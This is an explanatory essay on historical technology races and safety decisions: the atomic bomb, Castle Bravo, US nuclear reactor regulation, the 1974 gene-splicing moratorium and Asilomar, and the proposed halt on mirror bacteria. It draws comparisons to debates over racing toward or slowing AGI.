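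Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the project so that Hitler could not use a bomb unopposed. In an essay reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left that December, the only scientist known to have quit Los Alamos because Germany was out of the race. The project forbade him to discuss his reasons with colleagues, so his leaving could not prompt anyone else to reconsider. He did not tell the story publicly until 1985. Wellerstein (2012) cautions in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* that it is more complicated than the usual version.

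In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at Compton's laboratory in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent Washington a report opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They argued that the basic science was no secret, that other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years, and that dropping the bomb without warning would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control such weapons. The Franck Report proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place. Compton forwarded it with a note saying that it overlooked the lives a quick end to the war might save. CERN Courier describes his political outlook as markedly different from the Franck group's and closer to the government's nationalist aims.

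The forecast was accurate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. According to Ord, the Soviet project had only about 50 people in 1943 and became a top priority for Stalin after Hiroshima. But secrecy had already failed, because Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team, had given the Soviets a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. The American effort to beat Germany to the bomb had therefore helped the Soviet Union build its own. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had wanted to bring the Soviets in as partners before the bomb existed, and Roosevelt showed interest until Winston Churchill blocked the idea. Ord points out that, given the spying, the Americans would have lost little by following Bohr's plan. It is much less certain that Stalin would have kept to any agreement.

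### Castle Bravo

The Soviet test renewed the pressure to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, Fermi and other advisers opposed a crash programme in 1949, but President Truman ordered work to go ahead in January 1950. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers are usually said to have expected about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, though Ord gives their prediction as 5. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

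The mistake concerned the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the lighter kind of lithium, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with the deuterium, which happens about a hundred times as readily as deuterium fusing with itself, according to Chadwick and colleagues. The designers expected nothing useful from the other kind of lithium, lithium-7, and had removed much of it.

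They overlooked what very fast neutrons do to lithium-7. The fusion of tritium and deuterium produces many such neutrons, which split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The supposedly inert part of the fuel therefore supplied more tritium to burn, and the extra neutrons caused more fission in the bomb's uranium casing. Ord reports that lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6 did. It later became the standard main ingredient in American hydrogen bombs.

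The explosion sucked up coral from the reef, mixed it with radioactive debris and dropped it downwind as white ash. The ash fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and some children on Rongelap played in it. The US Navy had moved the people of Rongelap away before two much smaller tests in 1946. It did not move them in 1954, although even the predicted yield was more than 200 times that of either earlier bomb. The wind forecast had also worsened overnight, so the lithium error was only one of the causes.

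American ships took the islanders off Rongelap two days later. Many suffered vomiting, burns and hair loss, and most of the children under ten later developed thyroid growths. On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, announced that 236 islanders and 28 Americans had been exposed and that all were well. Three days later a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, reached port with 23 sick men aboard. The boat had been outside the official danger zone when the ash fell on it. Aikichi Kuboyama, the radio operator, died that September.

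The contaminated boat made the harm hard to hide. Japanese scientists analysed the ash, and Rotblat, by then working on medical physics in London, used their data to show that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission, so it had produced far more fallout than officials had admitted. Protests against testing spread from Japan to many other countries. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

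Ord uses Bravo to question the earlier calculation about the atmosphere. He argues that if some of the best physicists in the world could overlook a reaction in a device they had studied for years, nobody should have put the chance of a serious error in 1942 below 1 per cent. The comparison is somewhat harsh. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate estimate they could get, and were wrong by a factor of about three. LA-602 assumed the more dangerous case at every step, and an error of that size in the energy of a bomb would not have changed its conclusion. But Bravo shows that a team can be wrong because of something it left out, and a wide margin on the known reactions gives limited protection against that.

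### When losing is worse than racing

The best argument for building the bomb is that Nazi Germany might otherwise have been the only country to have one. Hitler would then have had a weapon that could destroy London and nothing to deter him from using it. Refusing to race because racing is dangerous would have left him to decide whether the bomb was used.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been 20 times as bad as the arms race that an Allied bomb was likely to start, and that an Allied bomb would have prevented the monopoly. Building one was then worthwhile if the chance of Germany getting a bomb was above 5 per cent. A sensible person could easily have put the chance higher than that in 1942, but hardly anyone could after Goudsmit's findings in November 1944. The same argument then favoured leaving the race, so the later work needed a different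 justification.

The argument has another limit. In the extreme case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival's victory is considered as bad as a disaster. By Buck's account, Compton did not think so even of a Nazi victory. He said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Losing to a hostile power can be worse than the ordinary dangers of racing, but it is hard to see how it could be worse than a catastrophe that kills both sides.

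To justify racing in a particular case, people would need evidence that the rival is really trying, could succeed, and would carry on if they stopped. They would also need reason to think the rival's victory would do more harm than the race, including any harm the race does by speeding the rival up. That is a lot to establish. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI, with China as the rival.

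The hydrogen bomb meets more of these conditions than the wartime project did after 1943. Soviet physicists were working on one before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did, and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His testimony is strong because he had no wish to flatter either government. It supports the view that the United States could not safely have given up research on the hydrogen bomb, but it does much less to justify exploding one upwind of Rongelap without first moving the people who lived there.

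## Nuclear power reactors, 1957–1979

Fear of falling behind the Soviet Union shaped civilian nuclear power as well as nuclear weapons. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), warned of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won. The next year Congress opened the technology to private companies and told the AEC both to promote the new industry and to keep it safe. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history of the agency that later took over the safety work, says these duties proved incompatible in a single agency. In 1955 another commissioner, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

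### From 60 megawatts to 1,000

A power reactor splits uranium nuclei to heat water, and the steam drives a turbine. America's first large civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 and could produce 60 megawatts (MW) of electricity. *Scaling and Learning in Nuclear Energy* (Spinrad, 1980) lists the first three that private companies ordered: Dresden 1 (200 MW, 1960), Yankee Rowe (175 MW, 1961) and Indian Point 1 (265 MW, 1962).

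Electricity companies then began to order plants much larger than any they had run. Indian Point 1 was still the largest commercial plant in operation when they announced each of the following, whose planned sizes come from Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*:

| Plant | Announced | Planned size (MW) | Largest commercial plant then running (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Yankee | 1962 | 550 | 265 | 2.1 |
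| Oyster Creek | 1963 | 515 | 265 | 1.9 |
| Dresden 2 | 1965 | 715 | 265 | 2.7 |
| Browns Ferry 1 and 2 | 1966 | 1,065 each | 265 | 4.0 |

The Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey started the rush of reactor orders. General Electric had not sold a reactor since 1961, and it was bidding against Westinghouse and the makers of coal-fired plants. It offered to build the whole plant for a fixed $66 million, under what was called a "turnkey" contract because, in theory, the buyer only had to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse copied the offer, and the two companies sold another twelve plants in the next three years, losing hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped offering turnkey contracts.

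The offers worked as advertising. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, up from a handful in 1965, and by 1967 nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity they bought. Orders also rose because utilities had begun to link their networks, so a company with a very large plant could sell its spare power, and because coal plants faced growing complaints about air pollution. But buyers could learn little from the fixed prices about what a reactor really cost. Philip Sporn, a retired utility president who called the rush the "great bandwagon market", pointed out early that General Electric had based its Oyster Creek price on extrapolation instead of experience.

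Manufacturers went straight to large plants because they expected them to cost less per unit of power. Spinrad gives the usual rule of thumb that a plant's cost depends mainly on the amount of material in it, which grows roughly with its surface area, while its output grows with its volume. Total cost should therefore rise as output to the power of two-thirds, which would make a 1,000 MW plant about 42 per cent cheaper per megawatt than a 200 MW plant. Nuclear plants were expensive to build, so without such savings they could not compete with coal.

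Designers had enlarged coal plants by extrapolation since the early 1950s, apparently with success. They had computers and stronger materials, and they allowed wide margins for error. Demand for electricity was doubling about every ten years, and a manufacturer that waited to see how a 500 MW reactor ran before offering a bigger one would probably have lost sales to its rival. But by the late 1960s even the coal plants were disappointing their owners. One executive had hoped that his huge new machines would run like the old ones, but reported that they did not.

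Before Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 MW. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and their caseload by about 600 per cent.

### Why size changed the safety problem

In an emergency, control rods slide into the reactor's core and stop the uranium fuel from splitting, but radioactive material already in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. Walker says this leftover heat is about 7 per cent of the reactor's previous heat output at the moment of shutdown. A plant turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so a 200 MW plant starts with about 40 MW of leftover heat and a 1,000 MW plant with about 210 MW. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the core.

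Engineers had always accepted that a core might melt. In a small plant, they were confident that the containment, a thick steel or concrete building around the reactor, would keep the radioactivity in even if molten fuel burned through the steel vessel that held the core. They lost that confidence with large plants, because the fuel gave off much more heat after shutdown and the manufacturers had not enlarged the containment in proportion. Molten fuel might sink through the concrete floor into the ground, which engineers called the China syndrome. It might also meet water and cause a steam explosion, or release substances that exploded when they combined.

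In a small plant, the containment would have protected the public even if every cooling system failed, but in a large plant that failure could also destroy the containment. Safety therefore came to depend on emergency cooling, the backup equipment that floods or sprays the core with water when the normal supply is lost.

The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, raised the problem in the summer of 1966, while reviewing a 916 MW reactor at Indian Point and another at Dresden. It approved both after the manufacturers promised stronger emergency cooling. It also drafted a letter urging the AEC to make great progress within two years toward designs that could survive a meltdown even if emergency cooling failed. The commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter, because it "might lead to misunderstanding by the public", and set up a task force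 instead.

Half of the task force's twelve members came from industry. In October 1967 the task force reported that a meltdown might breach the containment, but that utilities could rely on existing types of emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown. The AEC published the report with a press release that mentioned none of the findings.

Industry also disliked such questions. When the same advisers warned in 1965 that a reactor vessel might burst, one company representative complained that "they should have to prove the justification of their question". This went further than Kehoe, who had asked critics of leaded petrol to prove harm before anyone acted, but not to justify their questions.

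In October 1966, part of the core melted at the Fermi plant on Lake Erie. This was a small reactor cooled by liquid sodium instead of water, and the accident did no harm outside it. Two pieces of metal had come loose and blocked the coolant. The designers had added them as a safety feature, to spread out molten fuel if the core melted.

### The emergency cooling dispute

The AEC had planned a proper test, using a reactor in Idaho from which researchers would drain the coolant. It had hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but in 1971 it was still unfinished. Poor management and changes of plan caused some of the delay, and a shortage of money made it worse. The AEC's yearly spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The AEC gave priority to the fast breeder, a reactor that makes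 more fuel than it uses. Government budget officials had also asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing reactors it had judged to be safe.

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests to prepare for the large one. Their electrically heated model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break.

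The model had one cooling loop, while real plants have two to four, so the emergency water had fewer ways to reach the core. The tests therefore did not show that a real system would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, and the AEC had relied on the same kind of calculation to judge the large plants. Around the same time, researchers at Oak Ridge found that the metal tubes around the fuel might swell by more than 100 per cent in an accident, which could block the flow of water. Industry tests had put the limit at 60 per cent.

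The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet, and at first did not tell the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* ran the story on its front page on 26 May 1971. On 19 June the AEC issued temporary rules without waiting for its experts to finish their review. The main rule was that the fuel tubes must stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) in an accident, so some plants had to run at lower power. The estimated cut at two reactors in Florida was 7 or 8 per cent. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded in 1969, called the rules vague and wanted a halt to new licences. Some scientists at government laboratories privately shared some of the group's doubts.

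Public hearings that began in early 1972 took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, in which the AEC's experts disagreed with one another about the rules. Walker and Wellock describe the resulting changes as small but important. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) adds that the AEC took the rare step of applying them to plants it had already licensed. The secrecy probably did the industry more damage than the test results. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with no duty to promote nuclear power, started work in January 1975.

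### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

Two months later, a technician at Browns Ferry in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a lit candle when the flame ignited the insulation around electrical cables for the control room and safety systems. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors it affected. A nuclear plant's backup systems are much less useful if a single fire can reach all of them.

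In October 1975 a large government study led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that the risks of nuclear power were very small compared with those of events such as dam failures and air crashes. Critics replied that the study had missed many of the ways an accident could start. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

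On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape. The instruments did not clearly show what was happening. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water and reduced the flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted before experts understood the problem and flooded the core.

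Regulators had spent years preparing for a large pipe to break suddenly, but this accident began with a small fault that people made worse. Similar faults had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had gathered the reports and passed on the warning. The accident also did not settle the 1971 dispute, because it did not test whether emergency water would reach the core after a large pipe broke.

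The containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, gives an average dose of about 2 millirem for the 2 million people living within 50 miles. Someone who stood at the worst spot across the river for six days would have received less than 100 millirem, when the legal limit for a member of the public was 500 a year. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

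Those studies could not have detected a few extra cancers, but even the industry's harshest critics would have expected very few. In 1969 two scientists at a government laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, estimated that if every American received the permitted average dose of 170 millirem a year, there would be 17,000 extra cancers annually. They later raised this to 32,000. For a population of about 200 million, the higher figure means roughly one cancer for every million millirem of combined dose. The people around Three Mile Island received a combined dose of about 4 million millirem, so at that rate the accident would have caused about four cancers.

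The fear was much greater. The NRC's chairman worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, and the agency did not establish until the following day that the vessel held too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. One poll taken afterwards was the first in which more people opposed building new plants than supported it, though the public did not want to close existing ones.

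### Caught in time, or strangled?

American reactors did little direct harm to the public in these years, but they became extremely expensive. Yankee Rowe cost about $39 million, or $220 per kilowatt of capacity. Seabrook in New Hampshire, which received its operating licence in 1990, cost over $6 billion, or about $5,200 per kilowatt. General prices rose a little more than fourfold between 1960 and 1990, so the real cost per kilowatt rose about fivefold, although engineers had expected a large saving from their rule of thumb. After 1978 the NRC received no more applications to build plants. In 1962 the AEC had predicted that reactors might make up as much as half of the country's generating capacity by 2000, but their share remained far below that.

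One reading is that regulators and their critics caught the safety gap in time. The advisers' warnings of 1966 led manufacturers to strengthen emergency cooling before the large plants opened. At Three Mile Island, the containment building required at every commercial plant of this type limited the release of radioactive material. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building and spread radioactive material across a large part of Europe.

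Benson found that, among otherwise similar reactors, a 1 per cent longer review of the application to operate went with 0.4 per cent fewer reported safety incidents per month. The average review took 21 months for licences granted before July 1971, and 46 months for applications under review at that date. Taken literally, an increase of that size would go with about 27 per cent fewer incidents. Benson says the data cannot prove that longer reviews caused the improvement. The incidents were also minor, so the result is weak evidence about the chance of a meltdown.

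Three Mile Island is evidence both for and against this reading. The containment worked, but regulators had missed the way the accident began. It was only after the accident that they required much better operator training and set up an office to study faults across all plants.

On the other reading, regulators overreacted and kept a cleaner source of energy from spreading. The Breakthrough Institute points to two jumps in cost. The first followed a July 1971 federal appeals court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which required the AEC to study each reactor's wider environmental effects. Licensing stopped for about 18 months, and reactors completed under the new rules cost about 25 per cent more and took over two years longer to build. The second followed Three Mile Island, when the NRC introduced hundreds of new requirements. Reactors under construction at the time and later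 finished had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

The timing suggests that regulation played a part, but other things changed too. The Breakthrough Institute itself mentions the lack of standard designs and rising labour and material costs, and says that costs also rose in France and Britain, though more slowly. Spinrad dates the surge in orders to 1967–72 and attributes its end partly to slower growth in electricity demand, so the industry had stalled well before Three Mile Island. The Breakthrough Institute also calls the China syndrome "anti-nuclear lore", although the AEC's own advisers raised the alarm about it.

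Both readings seem partly right, because they fit different rules. It was reasonable to demand evidence that emergency cooling would work, since a failure could have been disastrous and some tests had gone wrong, though others had matched the predictions. The argument that regulators and the public overreacted is much stronger for their worries about tiny doses of radiation. In 1990 the NRC proposed to stop regulating materials that would expose nobody to more than 1 millirem a year. It shelved the idea after intense protests, in which people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges.

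### Why opponents of slowing AI use this case

Excessive caution can hurt people whom nobody can identify, just as leaded petrol did. When a utility cancelled a reactor and burned coal instead, the smoke presumably made some people ill, but no doctor could have traced a particular illness to the cancellation. Regulators will have to answer for approving a plant that melts down, but if they delay a safe one, the complaints will come mainly from its owner. Rules can therefore keep tightening after they have begun to do more harm than good. Opponents of slowing AI expect this to happen again. If AI could bring forward a new medicine by five years, a five-year slowdown would lead to the deaths of people the medicine would have saved, and few would attribute those deaths to a safety policy.

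This is a good reason to consider the harm any slowdown would do, and to be wary of rules that nobody can later relax. But whether slowing AI would be a mistake also depends on how much harm could come from not slowing it. After Three Mile Island, and even after Chernobyl, engineers could study what had gone wrong and change other reactors. People who fear losing control of AI doubt that anyone could make such corrections afterward. Their opponents can fairly reply that engineers could at least calculate how much heat a reactor would give off, while estimates of the danger from AI have a much weaker basis.

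The nuclear industry sold dozens of very large plants before anyone had run one or properly tested the emergency cooling, and owners then had to alter plants that were half built or already running. This history doesn't show that the industry would have done better by going faster. A few years of testing at around 500 MW might have been cheaper than those alterations, and might have preserved more of the public's trust. But neither General Electric nor Westinghouse had much reason to stop at that size while the other was selling plants twice as large.

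## Gene splicing and mirror life: research halted before harm

Biologists in the 1970s were competing for discoveries and prizes, just as reactor makers competed for orders. In 1974 the biologists agreed to postpone some of their experiments before the work had hurt anyone.

DNA is the long molecule that carries an organism's genes. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut it at particular points and join the pieces to DNA from another species. The technique is popularly called gene splicing, and its product is recombinant DNA. Researchers usually joined the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria then copied the foreign gene every time they divided.

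Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* explains why researchers chose *E. coli*. It grew easily, laboratories had used it for decades, and it was arguably better understood than any other species, including humans. But some strains live in the human gut, where they can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, objected when he heard about the plan. He and others feared that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes might escape the laboratory in a worker's gut, spread from person to person and cause cancers years later. Nobody knew how likely any of those steps was. If they had all happened, the harm might have been as hard to trace as that from leaded petrol. Berg postponed the experiment.

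### The letter of July 1974

Other laboratories soon had similar plans, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a group to consider the danger. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

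The letter's eleven signers also urged caution about putting any animal DNA into bacteria, because much of it contains sequences also found in tumour viruses. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write rules, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

Berg's group admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen. Robert Kehoe had promised to give up leaded petrol only if someone showed an actual hazard, whereas Berg's group put the burden of proof on themselves, as the people doing the work.

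Most gene splicing could continue during the halt, but many scientists still protested. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, it was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it. There were no inspectors, however, so it is safer to say that no breach has come to light. Time's *DOOMSDAY* found the nearest precedent in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. The physicists gave up less in one way, since they continued their experiments.

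### Asilomar, February 1975

The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists and a few lawyers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. They described four levels of containment:

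| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into the safest bacteria available | Laboratory staff only, no sucking up liquids by mouth, enclosed cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into weakened bacteria | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, low air pressure so that air flows into the room |
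| High | Making a virulent human disease bacterium resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were the new idea. Scientists at the meeting realised they could breed strains that would barely survive outside a laboratory, and Berg and colleagues expected these to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The official American rules later specified strains in which no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going outside the laboratory. Quantity still mattered, because a litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so a spill could leave about 10,000 survivors.

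Scientists were still not to splice DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms, splice genes for toxins, or grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful. The rules were to be strict at first and change as evidence came in. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence. Hardly anyone knew how long laboratory bacteria survived outdoors, and molecular biologists did not usually study this, so they would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

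### The official rules, and why they loosened

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, they were modeled on the meeting's recommendations. They set four laboratory levels, P1 to P4, and graded the weakened bacteria separately. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its federal funding.

Over the next few years, the feared accident came to look much less likely. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, could hardly be turned into an epidemic germ even on purpose. It had lived in laboratories so long that it did badly in the human gut. Government scientists also tested the tumour-virus fear directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria in a maximum-containment laboratory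 in Maryland. The bacteria were far less able to infect the mice than the virus itself.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and several more times after that. By the early 1980s, most experiments with K-12 were exempt. Results from one virus in one species could not rule out every danger, so the agency also relied on expert judgement and on several years of work without a known accident.

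### The insulin race

Competition strained the rules more than it had strained the halt. There was hardly any gene-splicing industry in 1974, though Stanford did apply for a patent on the technique that November, during the halt, naming two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, as inventors. Boyer founded Genentech, the first company to make drugs by gene splicing, in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar.

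The first big commercial goal was human insulin. People with diabetes were injecting insulin from pigs and cattle, and whoever got bacteria to make the human kind could expect a large market. Three groups were competing to do it: one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, and Genentech, working with chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles.

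The guidelines affected the three teams unequally. Splicing the natural human gene required the highest level of containment, which Harvard did not have, so in September 1978 Gilbert's team took its materials to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech had avoided the containment requirement by building its insulin gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules did not cover. It produced insulin in August and announced it in September. Eli Lilly began selling the product in the early 1980s.

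Early in 1977, researchers at UCSF breached the guidelines by using a plasmid called pBR322 to splice the rat insulin gene. An NIH committee had approved the plasmid, but the guidelines also required the agency to certify it, which it had not yet done. The researchers said they had misunderstood the procedure. They destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified plasmid and published in June. The public learned of the first attempt only in September, from a news article in *Science*, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists that November.

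The breach probably endangered nobody, since the NIH certified pBR322 in July. The race's role in it is less clear. Any laboratory could muddle its paperwork, but a group that expected to lose to Harvard had less reason to check. The months of public silence are more troubling than the use of the plasmid, because voluntary rules depend on people reporting their own mistakes.

The guidelines did not bind private companies unless they took federal money. Members of Congress proposed several bills in 1977 and 1978 to make the rules binding on everyone, but many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. The companies said they would comply anyway, and in 1980 the NIH set up a procedure for them to register their plans without revealing trade secrets. They had some reasons to keep their word, such as their reputations and the risk that Congress would pass a law after all. The 10-litre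 limit was too low for making insulin commercially, so the NIH granted exceptions.

Rival scientists stopped together in 1974, so competitors do sometimes wait. The guidelines also largely held once there was money to be made, despite one known breach at a leading laboratory and a large gap for industry. But they became looser as commercial pressure grew, so it is unknown whether companies would have followed strict rules for another ten years.

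### What made the halt possible

Four conditions seem to have mattered most:

- Few laboratories could do the work. Their leaders mostly knew one another, and a result from a forbidden experiment would have been hard to publish.
- They depended on the same public funders. In the United States, the NIH could make life difficult for anyone who ignored its advice.
- The halt was short and narrow. It lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment, so a biologist could work on something else in the meantime.
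- Fairly cheap experiments could show whether the fear was justified. Feeding bacteria to mice costs very little compared with building a reactor.

A fifth condition was that nobody would lose their place if everyone stopped, and the discoveries would still be there seven months later. This resembles the middle range of risk in the two-developer game, where each side is willing to be careful as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The few dozen people involved met at the same conferences and already trusted each other a good deal.

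### What critics say about Asilomar

The people who assessed the danger at Asilomar were mostly people who wanted to use the technique, and the public had no vote. When the NIH guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, decided that residents should have a say. It stopped the riskier work in the city for several months and appointed a review board of people from outside the field, who recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. This is only one city, but it counts against the idea that ordinary people would have banned research they did not understand.

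The Asilomar statement by Berg and colleagues also dealt only with accidents, not with deliberate weapons or the ethics of changing human genes. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in a few days, but it left out a serious danger. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, yet it ran a large secret programme and later used gene splicing in it, which voluntary restraint among university biologists could not prevent.

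Other critics think scientists overreacted. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. Nobody has traced an epidemic to gene-spliced *E. coli*, and researchers spent years working under rules that turned out to be stricter than necessary. The complaint is fair about the 1976 guidelines but much less fair about the halt. In 1974 nobody had the evidence that later reassured people, and the time to think was worth a seven-month delay. Still, because the danger proved small, Asilomar is not an example of scientists preventing a catastrophe. It shows that they could stop, but not whether they would have stopped for long enough if the danger had been real.

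### Mirror life

Fifty years later, biologists have called for a halt to research on mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Someone would have to build it, because ordinary life evolves in small steps and could not change all these parts at once.

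In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 authors had hoped to do so. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Katarzyna Adamala had worked towards mirror cells. Most of the group were initially sceptical of the danger.

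The argument against creating mirror bacteria starts with how the immune system detects bacteria. Its molecules recognise an intruder partly by shape, as a glove fits one hand and not the other. To produce antibodies, it usually has to cut up the intruder's proteins and display the pieces, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed it. A great many animals and plants could have the same weakness.

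Outdoors, viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less food, because much of what living things produce has the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can live on those. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

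Adamala and colleagues also reject the remedy that worked at Asilomar, which was to use weakened bacteria. Biologists could guard against accidents by making a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but once one existed, someone who wanted to do harm could fairly easily produce a version without that safeguard. Adamala and colleagues therefore oppose any research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and the production of a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They would not restrict work on individual mirror molecules, because these may make good drugs and cannot reproduce.

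Some biologists think the fear of mirror life is exaggerated. In the BBC Science Focus article *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"* (2026), David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also says that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Andrew Ellington told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones.

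In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) describes computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics work against mirror bacteria, but finds the evidence on immunity less certain. If Perrin is right about antibiotics, doctors could save many of their patients. But antibiotics would do little for wild animals or crops, and the possible damage to them is much of the case against mirror bacteria.

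### What funders and scientific bodies have done

The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American government grants from 2019, together worth nearly $4 million, for research to design and build mirror cells. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research with that goal had stopped, and that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed an appeal against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Asilomar has become a customary place for such discussions, and another group met there later that year to discuss living brain tissue grown in laboratories.

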